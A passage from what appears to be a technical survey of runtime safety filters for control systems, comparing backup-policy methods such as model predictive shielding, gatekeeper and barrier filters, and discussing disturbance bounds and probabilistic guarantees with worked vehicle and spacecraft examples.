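Sum-of-squares optimization can also produce a larger backup set and a new policy for it. In *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026) start from a known backup set B and search for a set E that contains B and lies within the constraints. From every state in E, the new policy must reach B within a fixed time, without leaving E or exceeding the actuators' limits. Once the system reaches B, the old policy takes over. Chun and colleagues prove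 that E is forward invariant under the combined policy, so the module can use E in place of B and apply its usual backup horizon to E.

Their first example is again a spacecraft that must not cross x₁ = 0. The old policy is full reverse thrust, and B contains the states with

x₁ ≤ −2 − ½(x₂ + 1)²

A spacecraft approaching at speed 1 has to be 4 units from the obstacle to be in B. Full reverse thrust relaxes this condition by one unit for every second of horizon, so with the 2-second horizon that Chun and colleagues use, a distance of 2 is enough. The spacecraft could stop in half a unit, so the original region is quite conservative. In the paper's plots, the new region is noticeably larger and the module intervenes later, but the paper gives no figures for the region's size. In a second example, a quadrotor model with four state variables, the intervention is delayed by less.

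The proof applies to polynomial models, so the quadrotor model uses a cubic in place of the sine function. The search may stop at a set that is only locally the largest, which makes the result more conservative but not less safe.

### Several backup policies at once

Designers can often find several small backup sets more easily than one large one. As with other invariant sets, the union of their recoverable regions is also valid, provided that the module records which policy passed the last check and switches to that policy when a backup is needed.

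*SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) combines the regions in a single filter that smoothly adjusts the proposed action instead of switching between policies. In one simulation, a satellite had to keep its heat shield within 80 degrees of a fixed direction. One backup policy returned the shield to that direction, and four others turned it to orientations 40 degrees away. With all five, the satellite could follow a commanded path along the edge of the permitted region, which it could not do with only one.

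In another simulation, a spacecraft orbited the asteroid Bennu with thrusters that could accelerate it at only 0.25 millimeters per second squared. It had to avoid a debris field and stay within 1,225 meters of the asteroid. Ong and colleagues used four circular orbits as the centers of backup sets, with a horizon of 5,000 seconds. The spacecraft followed its desired orbit more closely when they expanded all four sets with their backup policies than when they expanded only one set or joined the four without expanding them.

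Where regions overlap, the smooth filter needs a single action that satisfies its conditions for all of them. Ong and colleagues assume that such an action exists, which a switching module does not require. They also test each backup path only at sampled times and assume that it is safe in between. Chun and colleagues make a similar assumption for their filter. A designer can replace the assumption about safety between samples with a margin. If the distance to a violation can change by at most L per second and the samples are Δ seconds apart, a margin of LΔ/2 at every sample is enough, because no moment is more than Δ/2 from a sample.

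### Regions for different contexts

The recoverable region may also depend on the system's surroundings. A robot following a path can recover from a larger error on a straight stretch than in some bends, but a single region computed in advance has to be safe for every curvature. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges and compute a region for each.

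The robot must stay within one meter of its path. The program first finds an ellipsoid that is invariant for every curvature. It then divides the remaining states into cells and, for each cell, calculates a set containing all the paths that the backup policy could produce over 3.5 seconds. If all these paths stay within the one-meter limit and enter the ellipsoid, the cell belongs to the safe region. Otherwise the program splits the cell and tries again, down to a minimum size. This takes about 100 minutes for each backup policy. At run time, the module estimates which curvatures lie ahead and accepts an action only if the predicted state is in the safe regions for all of them. The decision takes 0.028 milliseconds on average, and the longest took 4.13 milliseconds, which is within the 50-millisecond control period.

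The module can choose between two backup policies, one with a larger region and one that recovers sooner. In simulation, the robot was on average 0.44 meters off its path when the module intervened, compared with 0.41 and 0.39 meters when the module had only one of them.

The proof for each cell holds only if the path's curvature stays within one range during the recovery. Jäger and colleagues argue that a state in the regions for two ranges is also safe if the path changes from one range to the other. This does not follow, because the first bend may carry the robot to a state from which it could not handle the second. The evidence that such changes are safe comes from 4,000 simulated runs on paths with random bends, in which the advanced controller steered the wrong way for three seconds and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 meters from the path.

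Those runs used the same equations as the proofs, which leave out wheel slip and the time the robot needs to change speed. On the physical robot, predicting one step ahead was not enough, and in the worst test the robot ended up 11.4 meters from its path. Jäger and colleagues then had the module predict further ahead under the advanced controller's action before testing the region. With 10 steps, the robot still crossed the one-meter limit three times when it used both backup policies. With 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, it stayed within 0.69 meters in every test on circular tracks.

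## Rules for accepting actions and how often they intervene

A decision module's backup policy determines which states are recoverable, but the module also needs a rule for deciding which of the advanced controller's actions to accept. Model predictive shielding, gatekeeper and the backup barrier filter are three such rules. Each keeps the system safe if its premises hold, but even with the same backup policy, they can differ greatly in how often they override the advanced controller unnecessarily.

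### Measuring conservatism

Conservatism means refusing actions that would have been safe. Chen and colleagues measure it by the size of the recoverable region. That size measures the backup policy, so it cannot distinguish between two rules that use the same backup policy.

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules using the *filter-inactive set*, which contains the states in which a rule leaves the advanced controller's action unchanged. This set also depends on the advanced controller, because a rule rejects fewer actions when the controller proposes nothing dangerous.

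The share of steps on which the advanced controller kept control is easy to measure in an experiment, but it treats a slight correction and an emergency stop alike. Hobbs and colleagues describe finer measures, such as the size of the difference between the proposed and actual actions, or the sum of that difference over time. None of these measures separates needless interventions from those that prevented a crash. To do that, we need to identify cases in which the advanced controller would have been safe on its own.

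### Three rules for one backup policy

Model predictive shielding is Bastani's name for the one-step check with a simulated backup. The module accepts an action if applying it for one period and then following the backup policy takes the system safely to the backup set within the backup horizon. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) describes the same rule and a version that checks the next state with a formula instead of simulating a path.

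*gatekeeper* (Agrawal, Chen and Panagou, 2022) introduced a rule that searches for the longest time the advanced controller could run before a safe switch to the backup policy. The module simulates the advanced controller for a time s, followed by the backup policy. It starts with the longest s allowed, the *search horizon*, and shortens s until a path passes the same test as in shielding. If the module finds such a path with s greater than zero, the advanced controller continues. If a later search finds no valid path, the system keeps following the last one that passed, much as Black-Box Simplex does.

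The backup barrier filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the state in the recoverable region. Let h(x) be the smallest safety margin along the backup policy's path from x, including the margin by which the path ends inside the backup set. The recoverable region is then exactly the set where h ≥ 0. Given a proposed action u₀, the filter solves

minimize |u − u₀|² over u in U, subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

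Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. It lets h fall quickly while h is large but not at all once h reaches zero, so the system cannot leave the region.

Because h is a minimum of many margins, it can have kinks where its derivative does not exist. Chen and colleagues therefore impose the condition on each margin along the path separately, and in practice on a finite sample of them. They also prove that some action always meets all these conditions. If the system follows the backup policy, the states ahead on its path do not change, and neither do their margins, so the backup policy's own action qualifies. (The margin at the end of the path needs an extra assumption, which limits the choice of α.)

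The car approaching the wall is moving at 20 m/s, and the advanced controller commands it to hold that speed. Shielding allows this as long as the gap is at least 42 meters. At 50 meters, gatekeeper calculates that the car can hold its speed for another 0.5 seconds and still have the 40 meters it needs to stop. In this example, gatekeeper makes the same decision as shielding at every check, because holding the speed for longer never makes it easier to stop.

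For the barrier filter, h is the surplus d − v²/10. If α(h) = ah for some constant a, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(ah/v − 1)

With a = 1 per second, the barrier filter lets the car hold 20 m/s only if the gap is at least 60 meters. It requires braking at 2.5 m/s² when the gap is 50 meters and at 4.25 m/s² when it is 43 meters. With a = 10 per second, it would intervene only when the gap fell below 42 meters, as shielding does. A smaller a makes the braking gentler but starts it earlier, so how conservative the filter is depends on a as well as on the backup policy.

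### Which states each rule accepts

Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts the advanced controller's action in every state where shielding does, provided that gatekeeper's search horizon is at least Δ, the time between checks. If shielding accepts, the path that follows the advanced controller for Δ and then the backup policy is valid. Gatekeeper's search includes this path, so the longest valid time it finds is at least Δ. Because that time is greater than zero, gatekeeper accepts too.

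The reverse is not true. Suppose the car must never stop on a railway crossing 10 meters wide, and the backup policy is full braking. The car is 41 meters from the crossing, moving at 20 m/s. After one more period at that speed, it would be 39 meters away, and braking from there would stop it on the tracks. Shielding therefore brakes now, and the car stops one meter before the crossing. Even at lower speeds, the car can never cross under shielding, because it would have to pass through states from which braking ends on the tracks.

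Gatekeeper also checks a path that holds the speed for 0.6 seconds and then brakes. The car starts braking 29 meters from the crossing and stops one meter beyond the far side. The path is valid, so the advanced controller keeps control. The backup policy could not safely take over during part of this path, but the module always has a complete path that it has verified.

The relation to the barrier filter is weaker. Kim and colleagues show that gatekeeper accepts in a state in the recoverable region if the filter doesn't change the advanced controller's commands there or at any nearby state in the region. Because the system moves continuously, it stays among those nearby states for some short time s, during which it moves exactly as the advanced controller commands. The filter keeps it in the recoverable region throughout, so the backup policy can take over after s, and the path that switches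 then is valid.

The argument fails for a state where the filter is inactive now but would step in immediately afterwards, because a suitable positive s may not exist. It also assumes that gatekeeper can test arbitrarily small values of s, but the practical version tests only multiples of Δ. For example, a barrier filter with a = 100 per second would let the car hold 20 m/s at 40.5 meters from the wall. Gatekeeper with 0.1-second steps would reject this, because the car would be 38.5 meters from the wall when it could first switch, too close to stop in time.

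These results compare decisions made in the same state. Once two rules make different decisions, their runs are in different states, and the rule that accepts more actions at first may intervene more later. Comparing the rules over a whole run therefore requires experiments.

### A corridor and a highway

Kim and colleagues tested all three rules in simulation, with five trials per task from random starting conditions. In the first task, a robot has to reach the end of a narrow corridor. An obstacle as wide as the corridor sweeps through it at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed, and reappears at the start after each pass. The advanced controller steers the robot straight toward the goal. The backup policy steers it into a pocket in the side wall to wait, or keeps it at the goal if it has already arrived.

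In the second task, a car drives at 10 m/s in a clear lane of a five-lane highway. The backup policy steers the car to an empty lane farther over, but another vehicle is moving in the lane between.

| | Barrier filter | Shielding | Gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Corridor: steps under the advanced controller** | 28.8% | 55.3% | 87.5% |
| **Corridor: goal reached** | no | no | yes |
| **Highway: steps under the advanced controller** | 60.8% | 67.5% | 100% |

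In the corridor, the barrier filter and shielding sent the robot back to the pocket each time the obstacle approached, so it stayed safe but never reached the goal. Gatekeeper also sent the robot into the pocket for the obstacle's first pass, but then let it leave, and it reached the goal. On average, gatekeeper had verified the next 6 seconds of the advanced controller's path, while shielding checks only one step of 0.1 seconds.

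The highway results show conservatism more clearly than the corridor results, because some of the interventions in the corridor were needed. On the highway, the barrier filter intervened on 39.2 percent of steps and shielding on 32.5 percent, all unnecessarily, since the car could safely have stayed in its lane the whole way.

Five trials is a small sample. Both tasks also favor gatekeeper, because the backup maneuver leads away from where the advanced controller is going. Dimitra Panagou is an author of both the comparison and the original gatekeeper paper. A different α would have changed the barrier filter's results. The figures therefore show that the rules can differ greatly with the same backup policy, but not how much they differ in a typical application.

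### How a poor backup policy blocks good actions

Shielding and the barrier filter judge an action by what the backup policy would do after it, which Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". This caused problems for the highway car. It could safely stay in its lane, but changing lanes would sometimes have brought it too close to the other vehicle. When a safe lane change was about to become impossible, both rules steered the car to keep one possible.

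Agrawal and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated firefighting mission. A helicopter had to follow the edge of a spreading fire for 50 minutes, staying 100 meters away and flying at 15 m/s. With the planner alone, it flew 32 meters into the fire. An earlier backup-based filter, whose backup policy flew at right angles to the desired course, kept it out of the fire but at an average distance of 240 meters and a speed of 10.1 m/s. With gatekeeper, it stayed safe at an average of 108 meters and 14.9 m/s.

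A designer can also address the problem by improving the backup policy. Suppose the policy at the railway crossing brakes only when the car would stop clear of the tracks, and holds its speed until then. Shielding then accepts the approach at 41 meters too. Jäger and colleagues note more generally that checks covering a single control period take little computation but become conservative when the region they test against is too small.

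Another option is to make each rejection less disruptive. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps shielding's test, and so rejects the same actions in the same states, but replaces the backup action with one chosen by a planner. The planner uses the learned controller's estimates of long-term reward to look for actions that advance the task, so a rejection need not interrupt it. Its plan may pass only through states from which the ordinary backup policy could recover.

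*Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes a barrier filter that instead chooses among many fallback maneuvers. In simulation, a robot moved through hospital corridors where stretchers, moving slightly faster than the robot, filled the full width. With a single backup policy that retraced the robot's route, gatekeeper succeeded in 14 of 100 cases, shielding in 4 and the barrier filter in none. A barrier filter with a library of maneuvers, including entering nearby rooms, succeeded in 86.

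Having more maneuvers was not enough by itself. The successful version of the filter picked the maneuver that left the largest set of actions available. With the same library, a version that picked the maneuver requiring the smallest change to the proposed action succeeded only once. It tended to let the robot continue until it was too late to escape. Intervening as little as possible at each step can therefore lead to a worse result over the whole run.

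The single-policy rules failed in these tests because newly detected obstacles invalidated their backup policies, which had been safe only in the original surroundings. The rules' safety theorems do not cover this case. The successful filter checked its maneuvers only 7.2 seconds ahead, so it did not guarantee safety for unlimited time either. The ranking changed when a simulated quadrotor flew among 48 moving obstacles. The ordinary barrier filter succeeded in 85 of 100 trials, while shielding and gatekeeper failed in all of them.

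### Predicting the advanced controller

Gatekeeper's greater freedom depends on knowing what the advanced controller will do over the next few seconds. Shielding needs only the action the controller is proposing now, so it works with a human pilot or an unpredictable program.

Suppose gatekeeper has verified a path at the railway crossing that holds 20 m/s for 0.6 seconds and then brakes. If the advanced controller unexpectedly brakes hard after 0.3 seconds, when the car is 35 meters from the crossing, the car will stop in the middle of the tracks. Gatekeeper can prevent this by following the path it verified, regardless of what the advanced controller commands.

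Agrawal and colleagues take this approach, using a planner as the advanced controller and a separate tracking controller to follow the verified version of the planner's trajectory. In Kim and colleagues' version, the advanced controller itself keeps acting until the verified time runs out or the module searches again. This is safe only if the advanced controller behaves as it did in the simulation.

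How often gatekeeper intervenes also depends on its search horizon. If it could look only 0.5 seconds ahead at the crossing, every path it tried would end on the tracks, and it would brake just as shielding does. Kim and colleagues warn that a short horizon or a coarse choice of switching times can make the two rules almost indistinguishable. A longer search takes more computation. In the corridor, gatekeeper needed 10.86 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.31 for shielding. Testing all the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's time to 1.30 milliseconds without changing the robot's behavior.

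Black-Box Simplex can allow a crossing of the tracks without predicting the advanced controller, which supplies only the first command of each plan. A planner supplies the rest, and here it could propose holding the speed for six periods and then braking. But whether a good action is accepted now depends on how good the planner is. When Mehmood and colleagues weakened the planner in a test with seven robots, it produced a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected that plan and sent the robots along the stored one, even though the fault lay in the new backup plan and not in the advanced controller's command.

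The other simulations suggest that a capable planner leaves little unnecessary distance between vehicles. In the test with twelve robots, the module kept every pair at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required minimum of 1.7. Fifteen F-16s flying toward each other across a circle 90,000 feet wide came as close as 1,500.5 feet, with a required minimum of 1,500. The original collision-avoidance networks had let two of the aircraft collide. Under Black-Box Simplex, the aircraft circled as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

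A separation this close to the limit means the module did not keep the vehicles farther apart than the constraint required, but it is only indirect evidence of how often the module intervened. Each figure also comes from a single run with evenly spaced vehicles, and Mehmood and colleagues do not report the share of steps in which the advanced controller remained in control of the aircraft.

### Chatter from abrupt switching

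Engineers call rapid switching between the two controllers *chatter*. For example, a shielded car following a slower one may alternate between throttle and hard braking as the advanced controller repeatedly accelerates to close the gap.

Chatter can also undermine safety. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) explains that the safety guarantee depends on bounds on the model's error, and these bounds may be wrong for rapid input changes that engineers did not consider when they fitted the model. The paper reduces chatter by making the filter predict further ahead.

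Rapid switching can occur even without an aggressive advanced controller. Kaynama and colleagues point out that small rounding errors can push the state back and forth across the boundary where control switches. A disturbance that alternately pushes the state inward and outward can have the same effect. They suggest changing gradually from one control law to the other as the state nears the boundary. Without disturbances, the state then approaches the boundary but doesn't reach it, so it takes a larger error to trigger a switch.

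The barrier filter can make a similarly gradual change. With a = 1 per second, the car approaching the wall at 20 m/s starts to brake gently at 60 meters and brakes harder as its surplus shrinks. Under shielding, it would keep its speed for about another 18 meters and then brake at full strength.

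## What the argument requires of disturbances

The safety theorem covers every disturbance in a set W, which the designer must specify. If W is bounded, the module can allow for the worst case by keeping a larger margin. If the disturbance is random and has no upper limit, no margin guarantees safety, and the module can only keep the chance of failure small.

### The car with an unknown push

Suppose the car is traveling at 20 m/s, the advanced controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², and an unknown push changes the acceleration by up to 0.2 m/s² in either direction, about the effect of a 2 percent slope. In the worst case, the push acts toward the wall throughout the coming period and any stop that follows.

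After one period, the car would have covered 2.011 meters and would be moving at 20.22 m/s. Full braking would then slow it at only 4.8 m/s², so it would need 20.22²/9.6 = 42.59 meters to stop. The module should therefore accept the proposal only if the gap is at least 44.60 meters, compared with 42.81 meters without the push. Only 8 centimeters of the extra 1.79 meters come from the higher speed and longer distance in the coming period, and the rest comes from the weaker braking.

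The module needs to test only the steady worst-case push, because every other push leaves the car with at least as much room. If the car slows at a rate a during one period of full braking, the surplus d − v²/9.6 changes by

(a/4.8 − 1) × (distance covered in the period)

Since a is always between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², the surplus never falls. The region d ≥ v²/9.6 is therefore robustly invariant, even if the push changes at every step.

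### Where the uncertainty stops growing

The same push makes a one-minute prediction wrong by 360 meters, as calculated in the first section. The module avoids this because each check starts from a new measurement and each prediction ends with the car parked. Error accumulates over one control period and the backup path, which together last 4.3 seconds here. After that, the brakes hold the car still, so the error stays at 1.79 meters.

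For a general system, the module has to follow a set of possible states instead of a single path. Let X₀ contain every state that could follow the proposed action u, and let each later set contain every state that one more step of the backup policy π could produce:

X₀ = all f(x, u, w) with w in W

Xₖ₊₁ = all f(y, π(y), w) with y in Xₖ and w in W

The module accepts u if all the sets from X₀ to X_T lie in the constraint set and X_T lies in the backup set. The backup set must be robustly invariant, so that no later disturbance can take the system out of it. The module usually can't compute the sets X₀ to X_T exactly, but it can test larger sets that contain them, because if the larger sets pass, so do the true ones.

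As the example x' = 0.9x + w showed, a robustly invariant backup set generally needs feedback that pulls the state back toward a target, and it must be large enough to contain the effects of disturbances that the feedback hasn't yet corrected. Suppose that at each step the feedback shrinks the distance from the target state to a fraction α of its size, and the disturbance adds at most D. Then a ball of radius r around the target is robustly invariant if αr + D ≤ r, or equivalently r ≥ D/(1 − α).

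Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, use this condition to build backup sets for nonlinear systems. They design the feedback for a linear model that is accurate near the target state, and treat the model's error as part of the disturbance. That error grows with the square of the distance from the target, so a ball around the target can fail the condition by being too large, as well as by being too small.

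One example is the system x' = 0.9x + 0.1x|x| + w, where the linear model omits the middle term. If |w| is at most 0.02, the interval from −r to r is robustly invariant for every r between 0.28 and 0.72. In a smaller interval, the disturbance can outweigh the linear term's pull toward 0, and in a larger one, the nonlinear term cancels too much of that pull. If w can reach 0.03, no value of r works, because a constant disturbance of 0.03 drives the state upward from 0 without limit.

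A different feedback rule might keep that system safe, but some disturbances are too strong for any rule. Suppose a spacecraft must not cross an obstacle, its thrusters can accelerate it at up to 1, and an unknown disturbance can accelerate it toward the obstacle at up to 1.2. Even under full reverse thrust, the net acceleration toward the obstacle can be 0.2. A spacecraft that starts at rest 10 units away then reaches the obstacle in 10 seconds. Starting farther away only delays this, so the viability kernel is empty.

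### Enclosing the possible states in a box

One fast method encloses the possible states in a box, with a lower and upper limit for each state variable, and updates the limits using a property called *mixed monotonicity*.

In the braking car example, a higher speed makes the gap shrink faster, so the lower bound on the gap must be calculated from the upper bound on the speed, and the upper bound on the gap from the lower bound on the speed. The upper bound on the speed always uses the push toward the wall, and the lower bound always uses the push away from it. After 2 seconds of full braking from 20 m/s, the speed is between 9.6 and 10.4 m/s, and the car has covered between 29.6 and 30.4 meters.

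A single simulation with twice as many variables therefore covers infinitely many possible disturbances. But the box also includes combinations that cannot occur. A car still moving at 10.4 m/s must have traveled 30.4 meters, yet the box also contains that speed with a distance of only 29.6 meters.

In general, the designer needs a *decomposition function*, which separates the ways each variable and disturbance raises or lowers the rates of change. Every system with locally Lipschitz dynamics has a decomposition function that gives the tightest boxes this method can produce, but computing it may require solving a hard optimization problem at every step, so designers often settle for a looser function that is quick to evaluate.

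In *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (2022), Abate, Mote and colleagues tested the method on a spacecraft simulator at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The simulator floats on an air bearing and turns with compressed-air thrusters. A person with a joystick tried to point the simulator's laser into a ring, and the module had to keep the laser at least 5 degrees from the ring's center.

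At each check, the module predicted 0.6 seconds of the joystick command followed by 15 seconds of the backup policy. It accepted the command if none of the predicted boxes violated the pointing limit and the last one lay inside the backup set. Computing all 156 boxes took about 1 millisecond, and a new command was due every 100 milliseconds. The module took control when necessary, and the laser never crossed the limit.

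The guarantee assumes an accurate model and disturbance torques of at most 0.02 newton-meters about each axis. The thrusters could deliver 0.5 newton-meters about two axes and 2 about the third. Abate and colleagues describe a conflict in designing the backup set, because strong feedback resists disturbances better but demands more torque than the thrusters can deliver when the spacecraft is far from its target.

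The module can also switch to the backup policy earlier than the verified path assumes. That path continues the joystick command for 0.6 seconds, but if the module rejects the next command after 0.1 seconds, the backup policy takes over half a second early. As with gatekeeper at the railway crossing, showing that a later switch is safe does not prove that an earlier one is. Continuing the command for only one control period in the verified path would fix this.

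Llanes, Abate and Coogan, in *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, used the same kind of boxes in a barrier filter for two small drones. The backup policy acted like springs and dampers that held the drones one meter apart horizontally and vertically. When an unsafe controller sent both drones to the same point, the filter kept them apart. Each decision usually took about 3 milliseconds, fast enough to run the filter 100 times a second. The filter evaluates its safety function at every corner of the box, so each added variable doubles the number of evaluations, and this model's eight variables require 256.

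The flight shows that the computation is fast enough for drones, but it allowed for only tiny disturbances. The largest was an acceleration of 0.0001 m/s², which for a 700-gram drone is a force equal to the weight of 7 milligrams. Drafts and motor errors can easily exceed this, so the theorem does not explain why the drones stayed apart.

### A margin around one predicted path

Another method simulates a single backup path without disturbances and surrounds it with a margin that widens with time. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, add such a margin to the backup barrier filter. If the disturbance has size at most D, the true state after τ seconds of the backup policy lies within

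(D/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1)

of the predicted one, where L limits how fast the backup policy's velocities can differ between nearby states. The filter requires the entire ball of this radius to satisfy the constraints at each moment, and the last ball to lie inside the backup set. It also allows for the effect of the disturbance on the system before the backup policy takes over. All this adds almost no computation.

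The formula works for a wide class of systems, but the radius it gives grows exponentially with time. In the paper's first example, a double integrator (a position and a velocity with a controlled acceleration) must keep its position at or below 0, with D = 0.08 and L = 1. The radius is 0.2 after 1.25 seconds and 1,762 after 10 seconds, when the true error is only about 4. A longer backup horizon can therefore make the filter more conservative. With a horizon of T seconds, the condition at the end of the path limits the approach speed to T − 0.08(e^T − 1). This limit rises to 1.6 at about 2.5 seconds and then falls. With a horizon above 3.9 seconds, the filter would reject even a system at rest.

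Feedback gives a much tighter bound. If the backup policy draws neighboring paths together at a rate k, the radius is at most (D/k)(1 − e^(−kτ)), which never exceeds D/k. Van Wijk and colleagues used this bound in a simulation of a spacecraft that must not spin faster than 1 radian per second. Their filter kept the spacecraft within the limit, while a filter that did not account for disturbances let it exceed the limit several times.

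The theorem also assumes that the backup set is robustly invariant, and neither example quite satisfies this. In the first example, the disturbance can change the position directly. A system at rest at the position limit is in the backup set, but it can drift about 0.002 units past the limit before full reverse acceleration turns it back. Requiring a system at the limit to be moving away from it at a speed of at least 0.08 would fix this.

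The second example has a more serious problem. The disturbance can reach 0.1 rad/s² about an axis with a moment of inertia of 12 kg·m². Canceling it would take 1.2 N·m of torque, but the spacecraft can apply at most 1 N·m. A steady disturbance of that size could therefore push the spacecraft out of the backup set whatever the controller did. The simulated disturbance kept changing direction, so the run did not test this case.

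The filter may also find no action that meets all its conditions. The backup policy then takes over until the filter finds one, which preserves the guarantee as long as the backup set is robustly invariant.

### Estimating the disturbance during operation

Allowing for the worst disturbance at every moment is overly cautious if the actual disturbance is weak or steady. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the disturbance from the difference between the measured motion and the model's prediction. The filter includes this estimate when it simulates the backup path, so its margin only has to cover the error in the estimate.

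For one simple estimator, the error after t seconds is at most

D·e^(−λt) + (S/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

where D is again the largest possible disturbance, S is the fastest rate at which it can change, and λ is a gain that the designer chooses. The first term is the initial ignorance, which fades. The second is the estimator's lag behind a changing disturbance. In one simulation, D was 0.08 and S was 0.016 per second. With a gain of 2 per second, for example, the bound would fall from 0.08 to 0.008. If the disturbance is constant, it falls to zero.

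The filter cannot update its estimate along a backup path that has not happened yet, so the error bound grows again by S for every second of that path. The backup set must still withstand the full disturbance D, because a disturbance that is weak now may be strong later.

In simulations of a double integrator with the same position limit, the new filter allowed higher speeds than the 2024 version and kept the system safe. A filter that ignored the disturbance let the system cross the limit. In another simulation, a quadrotor lost contact with its operator while wind accelerated it sideways at 1 m/s² and vertically at up to 0.5 m/s². The new filter kept it from hitting the ground. Because the quadrotor model has six state variables, the filter had to solve 78 differential equations at each decision, compared with 42 for the ordinary backup filter.

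The method needs reliable values for both D and S, and this estimator also needs exact measurements of the state. A sudden gust can stay below D but change faster than S allows, and the true error may then exceed the calculated bound. The section "What the argument requires of the model, the sensors and the computer" covers disturbances outside the assumed limits, including errors in the model.

### Random disturbances without a bound

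Engineers often model wind or sensor noise with a normal distribution, which gives even very large disturbances a small positive probability. If such a disturbance adds directly to the state, no bounded set is invariant with certainty, because a large enough disturbance can move any state in the set out of it.

In the earlier example, x' = 0.9x + w, the interval from −1 to 1 is robustly invariant if w always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. If w instead has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, the state is outside the interval at about one step in 77,000 on average, or about once every two hours at ten steps a second.

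If each check has a chance p of failure and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in N checks is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each check fails independently with probability p equal to one in a million, and there are ten checks a second, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is about 3.5 percent. Even if failures are not independent, the chance is at most Np, or 3.6 percent, where N is the 36,000 checks made in that hour. If the chance of failure stays constant at every check, a failure is certain over unlimited time, however small p is.

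The system also needs more margin if pushes persist than if they are independent from one moment to the next. Suppose the push on the car has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s². If it takes a new, independent value every 0.1 seconds, the pushes mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of the stopping point is about 8 centimeters. If a single random push lasts for the entire stop, the standard deviation is more than 40 centimeters. The robust calculation covers both cases because it assumes that the worst push lasts for the entire stop, but this requires a bound on the size of the push.

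### What robust and statistical shielding prove

Two extensions of model predictive shielding handle random disturbances by simulating many possible futures at each check. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, simulate the backup policy repeatedly under random disturbances and fit a box around the states reached at each time step. The module accepts an action if every box satisfies the constraints and the last one lies inside the backup set.

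Li and Bastani's theorem covers one step. If the system can probably recover from its current state, then with high probability it can also probably recover from the next one. "With high probability" allows for unlucky simulations that make the boxes too small, and "probably" allows for the disturbances themselves. Li and Bastani point out that their assumptions rule out a guarantee for unlimited time, because every step carries some chance of a disturbance large enough to cause a failure.

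The number of simulations needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the share of possible states that a box may miss. Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations. For four state variables, their formula guarantees with 95 percent confidence only that each box contains about 85 percent of the possible states. To save time, they also reused boxes computed from one starting state, and they estimated the backup set from simulations without proving it invariant. They acknowledge that the theorem does not hold with these shortcuts.

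The method nonetheless kept the system safe in every test on a cart balancing a pole and on two simulated vehicles avoiding obstacles. Each experiment had 150 runs, covering 50 scenarios with three random seeds. If none of 150 independent runs fails, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 2 percent per run, but a 2 percent rate would be far too high for most safety-critical uses.

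Bastani and colleagues made the test more efficient by replacing the boxes with random simulations. Their module runs K simulations of one step of the learned controller followed by the backup policy, each with new random disturbances. It accepts the action only if every simulation reaches the backup set safely. If the chance of failing to recover is more than ε, the probability that all K simulations succeed is less than (1 − ε)^K. The designer chooses K so that this bound is smaller than δ, the acceptable chance of error. With both ε and δ at 5 percent, 59 simulations are enough.

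On the cart and pole, this took 0.39 seconds per decision, compared with an estimated 57 seconds for the earlier method at the same settings. At 1 percent, the times were 3 seconds and 33 minutes. Three seconds is still too slow for a controller that must act several times a second.

The statistical method does have a theorem for unlimited time, which relies on demanding more safety at every step. At step t, counting from zero, the permitted chance of failure is

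6ε / (π²(t + 1)²)

The chance of failure at each step shrinks over time so that these chances add up to ε, which means the total chance of failure never exceeds ε. The module reduces its permitted chance of error in the same way. The theorem also requires the disturbance to be bounded, because otherwise the backup set would not be invariant and the system could leave it after a successful recovery.

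The number of simulations per check rises roughly with the square of the elapsed time. Starting from 5 percent for both chances, a module running ten times a second would, after an hour, need about a trillion simulations for each decision. Bastani and colleagues therefore expect practical versions to keep the settings constant, as in their own experiments, which leaves only a guarantee for each step. If the system had a 5 percent chance of failure at every step, it would almost certainly fail within 200 steps.

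The actual failure rate was much lower. In tests on the cart and pole and a simulated bicycle, all 100 runs of each version were safe, including runs with obstacles or noise that the learned controller had not met in training. Some of these runs added normally distributed noise, which violates even the theorem's assumption that disturbances are bounded.

### When a probability is enough

A probabilistic guarantee can be useful when the mission is short. A drone that flies for ten minutes with ten checks a second makes 6,000 checks. If the chance of failure at each check is at most one in six million, the chance of losing the drone on that flight is at most one in a thousand. The operator of a cheap drone over an empty field may accept this risk, and could accept a higher one to make the drone less conservative.

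Commercial aviation's "extremely improbable" rate of one in a billion per flight hour is much stricter. At ten checks a second, a billion hours contain 3.6 × 10¹³ checks, so the chance of failure at each check must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Statistical shielding would need about 10¹⁵ simulations per check to confirm this, which would take more than 200,000 years at the speed Bastani and colleagues measured.

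Calculating from a known distribution takes much less work. For a normal distribution, the chance that a push in one direction exceeds 4.75 standard deviations is one in a million, and the chance that it exceeds 7.5 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. A designer could therefore set the bound at 7.5 standard deviations and use the robust check. Over any number of checks, the chance of failure would then be at most the chance that some push in that time exceeds the bound.

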